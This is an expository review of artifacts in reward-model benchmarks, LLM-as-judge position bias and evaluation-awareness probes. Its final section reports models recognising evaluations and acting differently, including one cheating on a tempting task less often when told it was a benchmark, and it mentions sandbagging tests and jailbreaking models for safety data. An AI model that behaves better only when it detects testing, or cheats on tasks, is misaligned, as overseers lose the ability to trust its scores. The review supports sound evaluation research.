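RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Wang, Zeng and colleagues report that in its mathematics items, the chosen responses put the final answer in a box (the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`), while the rejected responses put it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model could therefore pick the right response by its notation, without checking the mathematics. Label shuffling and a random split would both miss this artifact, but a one-line rule that looks for the box would expose it.

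The second artifact is in the labels. GPT-4 decided which response was correct for some of RewardBench's harder chat items, and some of the reward models tested on the benchmark had trained on preferences generated by GPT-4. Those models could gain points by sharing GPT-4's mistakes. Having people relabel the items would reveal this, but a trivial baseline probably would not, since the text may contain no simple cue.

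Wang, Zeng and colleagues don't estimate how much either artifact raised any model's score. They stopped using RewardBench partly because of the artifacts and partly because the best models already scored above 95%.

### What RewardBench 2 changed

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a new benchmark of 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. Most items have one chosen response and three rejected ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time instead of 50%. The responses come from 20 models, and some were written by people. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

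They also tested whether it matters that the responses to one prompt come from different models. For the factuality items, they drew all four responses either from the same model or from a mixed pool. Neither version was clearly harder, and reward models' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. Differences between generators therefore seem to matter little in that subset.

How the errors arose mattered more. Some rejected responses contained natural mistakes, and others came from models instructed to insert subtle errors. The natural mistakes were harder for reward models to detect. The deliberate errors may have been more blatant, or the instruction may also have changed the style of the responses. Malik and colleagues kept both kinds because natural mistakes alone would have left too few items.

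All four responses to each instruction-following item, which tests a constraint such as avoiding the letter "u", came from the same model. If they had come from different models, a reward model might have scored a well-written response that broke the constraint above a poor one that followed it, and it would have been unclear which was better.

### Reward models prefer familiar text

Developers usually build a reward model by further training an existing language model, called its base model. Malik and colleagues checked whether reward models favor text from their own base model. They collected eight language models' responses to 977 prompts and had each reward model rank the responses. Because the responses differed in quality, they compared how different reward models ranked the same responses. Reward models built on Tulu, for example, ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models built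 on Llama or Qwen did. The preference was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when they compared reward models trained on the same preference data.

If one language model wrote most of the chosen responses in a benchmark, reward models built on that language model would have an unfair advantage. Using many models to write the responses reduces this advantage only if each one supplies chosen and rejected responses in similar proportions. That is difficult for safety items because most recent models correctly refuse harmful requests. Malik and colleagues therefore had to get many of the harmful responses from deliberately permissive models or by jailbreaking others. A reward model that gave lower scores to the permissive models' style would gain points on safety.

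A stricter test would hold out generators by removing every item that contains text from a reward model's own family, or from the models that wrote its training data, and recomputing the score. RewardBench 2, for example, includes text from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B, and Malik and colleagues also trained reward models starting from these models or close relatives of them. Removing items may change the benchmark's difficulty, so the evaluator should check whether the scores of reward models from other families change by as much. Removing whole families makes sense because cues in one language model's text often carry over to another's.

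### Searching for shortcuts automatically

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) automated the search for surface cues. GPT-4o read examples without their labels and proposed patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The method kept the patterns that predicted the label after correcting for the number tried, then tested them again on a held-out 30% of the data.

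They measured each pattern by its odds ratio, which is the odds that a response with the pattern has a given label, divided by the same odds for responses without it. An odds ratio of 1 means that the pattern is uninformative. They ran the search separately on the six parts of RewardBench 2:

| Subset | Source of the rejected responses | Example of a cue | Predicts | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
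| Safety | Models that complied with the request | Apologetic words | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Focus | Answers to a slightly different question | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Math | Wrong answers from the model pool | "Step by step" | Chosen | 3.75 |
| Factuality | Natural and deliberate errors | Markdown headings | Chosen | 2.83 |
| Ties | Wrong answers to questions with several right ones | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 |
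| Instruction following | The same model as the chosen response | None found | | |

The search found nothing in the one subset where all four responses always come from the same model. This is suggestive, but the subset has only 160 prompts, and each has its own constraint, so no single pattern would be likely to predict the label across all of them. Ravuru and Srivastava say they can't tell whether the subset has no surface cues or only cues that their patterns can't express.

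Length is a substantial cue in the focus subset. If three quarters of the responses are rejected ones, the published figures imply that about 58% of responses of 300 words or fewer are chosen ones, compared with 18% of longer responses. The effect is smaller in the ties subset, but Ravuru and Srivastava describe that subset as length-neutral by design. In both subsets, longer responses tend to be the wrong ones, so the familiar bias toward long responses would lower a reward model's score, and a penalty on length would raise it.

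Some of the patterns are probably not artifacts. For example, the names of the Hogwarts houses predict the chosen response in the ties subset, with an odds ratio of 3.60. This is more likely because one of the questions asks for a Hogwarts house than because of annotation noise, which is the explanation Ravuru and Srivastava give.

Ravuru and Srivastava say that their search recovers known biases of reward models, but this claim is too strong because they didn't use a reward model. In their own experiments on natural language inference, editing out the pattern with the highest odds ratio (10.01) had no significant effect on either of the two classifiers, although that test had only 27 examples.

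### When refusal wording is legitimate

The largest odds ratio in the search was 161, in the safety subset. The main text attributes it to "apologetic refusals", but in the detailed results it belongs to a narrower pattern, where the prompt asks for personal information and the response contains a refusal phrase. Apologetic words alone have an odds ratio of 25.5, as shown in the table.

These figures also rest on few responses. Every held-out response with the narrower pattern was a chosen one, which would make the plain odds ratio infinite. The 161 therefore probably includes the usual correction of adding 0.5 to each count. The held-out 30% of the safety subset would contain 135 chosen and 405 rejected responses. If 22 of the chosen ones and none of the rejected ones had the pattern, the result would be

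$$\frac{22.5 \times 405.5}{0.5 \times 113.5} \approx 161.$$

Similarly, the odds ratio of 25.5 for apologetic words is consistent with their appearing in eight chosen responses and one rejected response. Words such as "cannot" and "unable" have a lower odds ratio, 10.2, but are much more common. The figures imply that they occur in about 45% of chosen responses and 7% of rejected ones. A rule that picked a response containing one of these words, and guessed when that didn't determine the choice, would be right roughly half the time. That is twice the chance level but far below the best reward models' score of about 97% on safety.

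Whether these style differences are a flaw depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Each safety item pairs one refusal with three responses that comply, so refusing makes the chosen response better, and some wording has to express the refusal. Ravuru and Srivastava make a similar point about film reviews. Words like "excellent" predicted positive reviews, with odds ratios averaging about 5, but removing them while keeping the reviewer's opinion did not significantly change a classifier's predictions. They argue that sentiment words predict the label because the task measures sentiment.

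A reward model uses refusal wording as a shortcut when it raises a response's score for a phrase such as an apology, regardless of the request or the rest of the response. Input swapping can test for this. A refusal rewritten without the apology should keep its high score, and a harmful response should not score higher when an apology is added at the start. The benchmark also needs harmless requests that a model should answer, because otherwise a reward model that always preferred refusals would score 100% on the safety subset.

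### A benchmark that tested its own style

Ma and colleagues tested their own benchmark, Personalized RewardBench, for stylistic cues. It has 2,830 pairs of responses to questions from individual users, and each user has a list of points that a good answer should cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses in each pair, with instructions to cover those points in the chosen response and avoid them in the rejected one. Reward models therefore can't tell the responses apart by which model wrote them, but they could still use differences in style caused by the two instructions.

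Ma and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on style alone. One used the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". The other used five numbers: length, average sentence length, variety of vocabulary, amount of punctuation and number of sentences. Across the three topics in the benchmark, the classifiers' accuracy ranged from 61.4% to 65.0%. They conclude that style cannot reliably separate the responses. But chance is 50%, and the six standard reward models they tested averaged between 54% and 71%. The classifiers had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own data, but a score between 60% and 70% on this benchmark is still weak evidence that a reward model responds to what a user wants rather than to style.

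Next, they had another language model paraphrase every response, and the accuracy of the six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. This is better evidence, because it tests the reward models themselves. It shows that they don't depend much on exact wording, but a paraphrase can preserve length and structure. Ma and colleagues also report that the chosen and rejected responses had fewer words in common after paraphrasing, and take this as a sign that the stylistic fingerprint was gone. Less overlap means that the two responses had become less alike, which is no evidence that they were harder to tell apart. Running the style classifiers on the paraphrased text would have been a more direct test. (The accuracies before paraphrasing also differ from the paper's main results, by more than six points for two of the models.)

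The chosen and rejected responses also differ in general helpfulness, not only in how well they fit personal preferences. People rated the chosen responses between 4.89 and 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones between 4.30 and 4.55, so a reward model could do better than chance by preferring the generally more helpful response. Ma and colleagues partly acknowledge this, attributing the above-chance scores to overlap between personal and general preferences.

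### Biases that remain in reward models

A style cue in a benchmark matters more if reward models respond to it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one then ranked first on RewardBench 2, for several biases.

The test for length bias used school mathematics problems, where a correct solution can be short or long. Each problem came with a wrong answer (about 184 words on average), a short correct one (about 171) and a wordy correct one (about 477). A reward model without length bias should score the short correct answer above the wrong one as often as it does the wordy correct answer. All five reward models showed a significant difference between the two rates. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, favored wordy answers. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one,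 probably because their developers had tried to remove the original bias and overcorrected.

Fein and colleagues also moved the correct option among positions A to D in multiple-choice questions. All five reward models were sensitive to its position, with deviations of 2% to 28%. Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty.

To measure sensitivity to a language model's style, they calculated how typical each response was of one model compared with the others:

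$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname*{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x).$$

Here $s_m$ is the log probability that model $m$ assigns to the response, divided by the response's length in bytes. A high value means the text is unusually likely under model $m$. Across 4,800 responses and ten language models, the correlation between this value and the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but for some language models it was between 0.2 and 0.4. These correlations do not prove that the reward models use style, because the calculation doesn't control for quality and text that is typical of a strong model may be better.

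Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the length bias. They found a direction in each reward model's activations that separated long from short correct answers and subtracted it. In the DeBERTa model, this cut the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. Yet the five reward models' average accuracy on the benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. A good score on RewardBench 2 is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is free of length bias.

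### Removing one bias can strengthen another

In a follow-up, *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used a reward model to train a small Llama model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token it wrote. The penalty shortened the responses, as intended. But the model also began to express more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions, while its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty was responsible. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. The model can no longer gain reward through length, so it exploits another feature that the reward model scores highly.

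Part of the effect may be more direct, since qualifications take up words and a length penalty encourages a model to drop them. The reward model also already penalized wordy answers in the mathematics test, so the result doesn't cleanly show the effect of removing a preference for length. A developer who checked only response length would still have counted the penalty as a success.

Checking the reward model on a benchmark would not necessarily reveal the problem. Suppose that a developer estimates how strongly the reward $\tilde r$ depends on length in the benchmark data, and subtracts that much:

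$$\tilde r'(x,y) = \tilde r(x,y) - g_{\text{length}}\,\phi_{\text{length}}(x,y),$$

where $\phi_{\text{length}}$ is the response's length and $g_{\text{length}}$ is its coefficient in a linear regression of the reward on length and other features. On the same data, the new coefficient for length is exactly zero and the coefficients for the other features are unchanged. A second test for length bias on those data has to pass, whatever happens later. But a language model trained with the corrected reward writes new responses, in which length, confidence and flattery may be related in different ways.

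Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score based only on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the bias elsewhere or made the reward worse, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response. To tell these cases apart, evaluators need to examine what models produce after being optimized for the corrected reward, and to track several features at once. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two starting models and reporting changes in length, confidence and agreement with the user. They reviewed 30 published bias corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that the bias had gone.

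## Reward models scored with the wrong prompt

A reward model could use the style cues in preference benchmarks without reading the prompt. Researchers can check for this with input swapping, which means keeping the response and deleting, replacing or paraphrasing the prompt. "Canberra" should get a high score as an answer to a question about Australia's capital and a low one as an answer to a question about Brazil's. Rewording the question about Australia should change the score little. The score after deleting the question is harder to interpret, because there is no correct score for an answer without a question.

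### Mathematics without the question

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests four reward models on solutions to mathematics problems. Two are Skywork models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two are built on Llama 3.1 8B. The five datasets range from school problems (GSM8K) to competition problems (OlympiadBench).

For the smaller Skywork model, Xu and colleagues plotted the absolute difference between each solution's original score and its score after an edit. Deleting the question generally changed the scores least. Pairing the solution with a different question changed them moderately, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed them more, especially on GSM8K. Deleting everything but the final answer from the solution also changed the scores a lot. They conclude that reward models check whether a solution is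 coherent and do not really judge whether it solves the problem.

In a second experiment, a language model wrote 8 or 16 solutions to each problem and the reward model picked one. The table shows the exact percentage of problems solved, averaged over four datasets.

| Reward model | No reward model | Full input | Question deleted | Different question | First half of steps deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
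| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 | 65.5 |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 | 66.4 |
| Llama 8B, scoring whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 32.2 |
| Llama 8B, scoring each step | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 30.8 |

Without the question, the reward models still produced 71% to 93% of the accuracy improvement they produced with it. The percentages for the Skywork models are rough because those models improved accuracy by only two or three points with the question. Choosing among solutions to these problems is therefore a poor test of whether a reward model understands the question.

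But the reward models did use the question when they had one. A different question wiped out all or nearly all of the improvement for three of the four, whereas if they had ignored the question, a different one would have made no more difference than a missing one. A good reward model should also behave this way, because a correct solution to one problem is usually wrong for another, so its score should fall. Even a perfect grader would have little basis for choosing among candidates that all answer the wrong question. The same applies to changing the numbers. The absolute difference also hides whether a score rose or fell, which matters most when the question and answer don't match.

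The small effect of deleting the question has another possible explanation. Written solutions tend to repeat the quantities in the problem, so a reward model may be able to infer the question, or find an arithmetic error without it.

### Which prompt to substitute

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used a wider range of substitutions on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated two responses to each prompt for helpfulness. Each substitution helps separate one explanation for a change in score from the others.

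| Substitution | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| One fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." | How scores behave without the prompt's content |
| Four random prompts | The penalty for an unrelated prompt |
| The four nearest prompts, by shared words or by meaning | Whether the penalty remains when the wrong prompt is similar |
| Four random prompts of about the same length | Whether prompt length explains the penalty |
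| Three related prompts that ask for something else | Whether the model responds to the request or only to its topic |
| Three paraphrases | How much wording matters when the request stays the same |

They also reversed the test by pairing every prompt with the same generic reply, to see whether the prompt alone affects the score.

The next table shows the average drop in score for six reward models, in standard deviations of the original scores. The nearest prompts are those closest in meaning, and the last column shows the average size of the change, whether up or down.

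| Reward model | Random | Nearest | Same length | Related task | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 3.16 | 3.04 | 3.14 | 2.16 | 0.18 |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 3.60 | 3.31 | 3.62 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 0.14 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 3.65 | 3.16 | 3.65 | 1.90 | 0.17 |
| URM 8B | 3.25 | 3.12 | 3.25 | 2.16 | 0.20 |
| DPA Mistral 7B | 3.37 | 2.93 | 3.35 | 1.77 | 0.12 |

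The prompt affects the scores from all of these models. Between 88% and 99% of responses scored higher with their own prompt than with any of the four random ones, compared with 20% by chance. Prompt length has almost no effect on how much a wrong prompt lowers the score, and paraphrases change the scores far less than wrong prompts do.

The nearest prompts are a weaker control than they sound, because the nearest of about 500 prompts can still be about something else. The related tasks are a more demanding control, and for every model except Tulu the penalty was 29% to 48% smaller with them than with a random prompt. A good part of the random-prompt penalty therefore seems to come from the change of topic. Some reduction is appropriate, though, since a response may partly answer a related request. For the same reason, the penalty was only 0.70 to 1.29 when the new prompt was a sub-question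 of the original. People rated the responses only under their original prompts, so nobody knows how large any of these penalties should be.

A formatting mistake can make a reward model look as if it ignores the prompt. Five of the six models expect a special marker at the end of the input. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left this marker out, the penalty for a random prompt fell from 3.25 to 0.28 for URM and from 3.16 to 0.51 for Skywork V2. A small penalty is therefore good evidence that a model ignores the prompt only after the evaluator has checked the input format.

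The fixed instruction tests more directly whether these models need the prompt. The test compared responses to the same prompt in HelpSteer, an older dataset with four rated responses per prompt. With the original prompt, a human rating one standard deviation higher went with a score 0.34 to 0.54 standard deviations higher. With the fixed instruction, the difference in score was between −0.19 and 0.21 standard deviations. So without the original prompt, these models mostly lose their ability to rank responses to ordinary requests as people do. Some of the loss may occur because the fixed instruction is itself an unusual input.

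A reward model that passes these tests may still miss small departures from the prompt. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt fixed and wrote two long versions of each good response, one on topic and one that drifted slightly off it. An ordinary reward model with 9 billion parameters preferred the on-topic version 50.0% of the time, which is chance. They then trained a reward model with an extra signal, based on how well a decoder could reconstruct the prompt's representation from the response. This model preferred the on-topic version 64.2% of the time, but its accuracy on the safety items in RewardBench was 88.2%, against 89.7% for the ordinary model. The extra signal can count against a refusal, which looks off topic when the prompt asks for something harmful.

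### What pairwise accuracy cannot see

Even if a reward model reads the prompt, it may use it badly, for example by giving higher scores to every response to a certain kind of prompt. The usual benchmarks for reward models can't detect this. Let $c(x)$ be any function of the prompt alone, and add it to every score:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x).$$

For any two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt,

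$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) + c(x) - r(x,y_2) - c(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

Every comparison between responses to the same prompt therefore has the same result as before, so pairwise accuracy and the choice of the best response do not change. Bradley–Terry training also uses only the score differences within a prompt, so its loss does not penalize the offset, however large it is.

The offset matters when someone compares responses to different prompts. Suppose that a developer wants to keep the best two of these four responses as training data:

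| Prompt | Response | Human rating | Score | Score with 4 added for the second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name Australia's capital | Correct, with a helpful detail | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Name Australia's capital | Correct but terse | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Prove there are infinitely many primes | Proof with a gap | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Prove there are infinitely many primes | Wrong proof | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Both columns of scores rank the responses correctly within each prompt, so both have a pairwise accuracy of 100%. But the developer keeps the two answers about Australia (average rating 3.5) when using the original scores, and the two failed proofs (average rating 1.5) when using the scores with the offset. A single threshold for accepting responses would have the same problem.

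Pairwise accuracy can also favor the worse model in practice. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained two versions of a reward model with 1.7 billion parameters, one with an added loss term that pulled each prompt's average score toward its average human rating. The version without the term had slightly higher pairwise accuracy, 76.1% against 75.3%. But when each version picked its top 30% of responses across all prompts, the version without the term picked responses with an average rating 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. The gap went in the same direction in all five training runs.

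Replacing $x$ with $x'$ changes the penalty by $c(x) - c(x')$, so swapping prompts can reveal an offset, but the penalty doesn't measure fit alone. With random replacements, the offsets should roughly cancel on average, since any prompt is as likely to be the original as the replacement. They may not cancel for the related tasks, because a language model wrote those. If the offsets didn't favor the original prompt, it should score higher than all three related tasks 25% of the time when the generic reply takes the place of the real response. It did so 43% of the time for DPA and 47% for Skywork Llama, so part of their penalty for related tasks comes from the prompts.

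### Scores that cluster by prompt

To see how much scores depend on which prompt a response answers, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated the share of the variance that lies between prompts:

$$S = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

On HelpSteer2, this share was 0.34 to 0.64 for the six reward models and −0.01 for human ratings (the estimate can fall slightly below zero by chance). Two Claude models used as graders had shares of 0.46 and 0.50. People apparently found good and bad responses to nearly every prompt, while the models consistently scored responses to some prompts higher than responses to others.

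Human ratings are an uncertain standard for judging whether the excess is an artifact. The HelpSteer2 raters scored the two responses to a prompt in sequence, so they may have graded one against the other, which would hide real differences between prompts. On HelpSteer, where different people rated the responses independently, the human share was 0.26, and the reward models' shares were still higher, between 0.45 and 0.65. Noise in the human ratings could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

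The clustering could also arise without the prompt's text, because responses to the same prompt resemble one another and a reward model might score all of them highly for that reason. The six models' shares were still between 0.44 and 0.59 when the fixed instruction replaced every prompt on HelpSteer2. However, this may be a different kind of clustering. For two of the models, a prompt's average score under the fixed instruction correlated at only 0.13 or 0.14 with its average under the real prompt.

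### Subtracting the prompt's average score

If the prompt component were only an artifact, removing it should improve the selection of responses across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on 378 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each. For each prompt, they had two small language models write 12 more responses, averaged the reward model's scores for them, and subtracted that average from the original four scores. They then kept the top 30% of the original responses.

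The subtraction made the selection worse for all six reward models. The average helpfulness of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on the scale from 0 to 4. Skywork V2 had the largest drop, from 3.27 to 2.94. Random selection gives 2.83, so Skywork V2 lost about three quarters of its advantage over chance. The two Claude graders also did worse, by 0.10 and 0.22 points. On a set of prompts with constraints that a program can check, the share of selected responses that met the constraints fell by 6 to 11 percentage points across the six reward models.

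The prompt component therefore contains useful information, at least on these datasets. Some prompts get better responses than others, and the raw scores partly reflect this. Subtracting the average score of the 12 extra responses removes that information along with any arbitrary offset, because those responses also tend to be better when the prompt is easy. The experiment measures only the net effect, so a harmful offset could still be present if the useful component is larger.

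The case for keeping the component is weaker on HelpSteer2, where human ratings hardly differ between prompts. There, subtracting the score of the other response to the same prompt slightly raised the correlation between scores and ratings for four of the six models, but it did not improve the average rating of the selected responses for any of them.

### Swapping the order of two answers

Developers often use a language model as a judge instead of a reward model. The judge reads two answers and picks the better one. A common check is to present the same answers again in the opposite order. If the judge picks the answer shown first both times, at least one verdict is wrong.

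*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gave four judges 1,200 pairs of summaries of science articles, matched for length. When the judges had to choose a winner, they contradicted themselves on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Random guessing would give 50%.

DeepSeek-V3.1 has the highest figure, but its choices were not random. With the article placed before the summaries, it picked the first summary both times for 52% of pairs and the second both times for 1%. With the article placed after them, it picked the first both times for 7% and the second both times for 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article. A test with only one layout would have found a preference for the first or last summary and missed this more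 general pattern.

Results vary widely between judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 76% of pairs for Llama 3 8B and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) instead measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%, and found a difference of 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. This measure can't replace the rate of inconsistent verdicts, because a judge that guessed at random would also score close to zero. But the rate of inconsistent verdicts depends on how close the two answers are in quality, as *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) points out, so a judge can look unreliable because the evaluator chose difficult pairs.

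A judge can also become more consistent by declaring more ties. Zarei and colleagues had judges compare the summaries on one criterion at a time, and then also let them declare a tie and write an analysis before answering. Together, the two changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. But the judges then called the summaries equal in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons and named a consistent winner in only 9% to 29%. A judge that always answered "equal" would have no disagreement between orders.

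Swapping the order of the answers can't detect a bias unrelated to order. A judge that always picked the longer answer would give the same verdict in both orders. Before Zarei and colleagues matched the summaries for length, the longer one won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, and afterwards it still won 57%. Combining the verdicts from both orders has the same limitation, because it cancels only the preference for a position.

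A judge that ignored the article could also pass if it had stable tastes in prose. Detecting this requires changing or withholding the article, as with reward models. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a system revise its answers using feedback from a judge that could not see the material the answers had to respect. On instruction following and question answering, the final answers were worse than the unrevised ones, and on instruction following they got worse with each round.

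## Evaluation-awareness probes that respond to format

The checks described so far assume that a model treats a test prompt as it would treat the same prompt in deployment, or ordinary use. That assumption fails if the model recognizes the test and behaves differently because of it. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell an evaluation from deployment. It can produce an artifact that no check on a dataset will find, because the problem is in the model. Even if a benchmark had correct labels, no leakage and no surface cues, a model that behaves better when tested would still get a misleading score.

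Models are fairly good at recognizing evaluations when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures don't measure how often models, unprompted, consider whether they are being evaluated.

The effect of evaluation awareness on behavior varies. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when an added line said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). peralice calls the results very tentative. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen,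 2026) reports that six models did worse in safety evaluations than on comparable decisions in production. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them what it was testing shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. A developer therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from a safety score.

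Asking a model whether it is being tested brings up the idea of testing, and the model may not answer honestly. Probes avoid both problems because they read the model's activations instead of asking it.

### The earlier probes

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes for Llama 3.3 70B. Each probe was a direction, computed as the average activation on test-like examples minus the average on deployment-like ones. One training set contrasted textbook reasoning questions with real users' requests from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. The researchers eventually preferred a set that contrasted the answers "yes" and "no" to 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?"

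Nguyen and colleagues chose the best of 80 layers for each probe using 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), labeled as testing or deployment. On these prompts, the yes/no probe had an AUROC of 0.816 and the ShareGPT probe 0.794. The yes/no probe also transferred well to other datasets that contrasted mathematics and science benchmarks with user requests. Prompt length alone scored 0.584, a count of special characters 0.598 and random directions 0.517. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness, not spurious correlations.

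Some of Nguyen and colleagues' other results point the other way. A probe trained to distinguish true from false factual statements, a task unrelated to evaluation, reached 0.795. The random directions were also tested only at the layer already chosen for the trained probe, with no separate selection from the 80 layers. When Nguyen and colleagues read the prompts, they noticed that those classified as tests often had more structure or formatting. The user messages misclassified as tests included mathematics questions that looked like benchmark items.

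### What the held-out datasets had in common

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that word counts separate the two classes in the SAD prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. With shuffled labels the figure is 0.515, and with length alone it is 0.595. The test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, which contain words like "choice" and "would", while the deployment prompts are real requests, with words like "write" and "me". The weak length baseline had therefore been falsely reassuring. (The word counter trained on these labels and the probes did not, so their scores are not directly comparable.)

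The other datasets that Nguyen and colleagues used have the same problem. Their evaluation prompts are exam questions and their deployment prompts are requests, so a probe that detects exam questions would pass on all of them. Holding out a dataset could not expose this cue because all the datasets share the confound.

The yes/no probe classified 100% of prompts from an insider-trading test and 94% from a sandbagging test (in which a model hides its abilities) as test-like. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that such tests already look artificial to models. That may be true, but the probe could also be responding to the structure of the prompts.

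Noël measured how well a direction can score without containing any information about evaluation. He took 204 yes/no questions released with a later probe study and randomly reversed which answer counted as test-like:

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i \in \{-1,+1\}.$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations for the two answers to question $i$, and each sign $s_i$ is random. The score was the largest distance of AUROC from 0.5 at any layer, so the random directions were also scored at their best layer. Across four models and two prompt layouts, their scores were 70% to 116% of the published scores. No model's published score was two standard deviations above its random directions' scores under both layouts.

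### Crossing format with context

To separate the format of a prompt from its context, a dataset needs test items that look like chat and user requests that look like test items. Viliana Devbunova built one in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, with four kinds of prompt:

| Format | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
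| Free-form | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogues | ShareGPT messages |

The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, and the ShareGPT messages had a median of 113. Devbunova sampled the messages to match the questions in length, which left 1,076 of each. For the rewrites, DeepSeek-V3 turned suitable messages into multiple-choice questions or word problems, with instructions to keep the task, leave out the answer and not mention evaluation.

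DeepSeek sometimes included an answer in the multiple-choice rewrites anyway. A probe trained in the standard way, to distinguish benchmark questions from ShareGPT messages, classified 55% to 70% of the rewrites as evaluations with these answers present, and 94% to 95% after Devbunova removed them. The answers had hidden part of the effect of format. One likely reason is that the probe reads only the last token, and real benchmark prompts don't end with an answer.

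For each kind of prompt, the table shows the share that two probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified as evaluations. The second probe was trained on all four kinds.

| Training data | Benchmark questions | Free-form test items | ShareGPT messages | Reformatted messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Crossed | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe has a balanced accuracy of 99.4% on benchmark questions and ordinary ShareGPT messages, but below 3% on the other two kinds of prompt, where format points to the wrong label (a counter-correlated test). Its predictions match the format almost every time, and the results are nearly the same at the other layers.

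Two simpler controls did not reveal the probe's dependence on format. The standard probe's training prompts were matched for length, so length could not explain its score, but the format cue remained. Devbunova also had DeepSeek rewrite user messages in a formal, impersonal tone without changing their structure, and the probe still classified almost none of them as evaluations. A researcher who used only these two controls might have concluded that the probe did not depend on surface features.

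Following the format may not be a mistake. The labels record where the text came from, but a user's request written as a four-option question looks like a test, and a model might reasonably take it for one. A probe for what the model believes should then classify the request as an evaluation. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) put Devbunova's prompts directly to a range of models. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which Devbunova had probed, recognized over 90% of the benchmark questions as evaluations but also classified nearly all the reformatted messages that way. The standard probe may therefore have reflected the model's own judgment fairly accurately.

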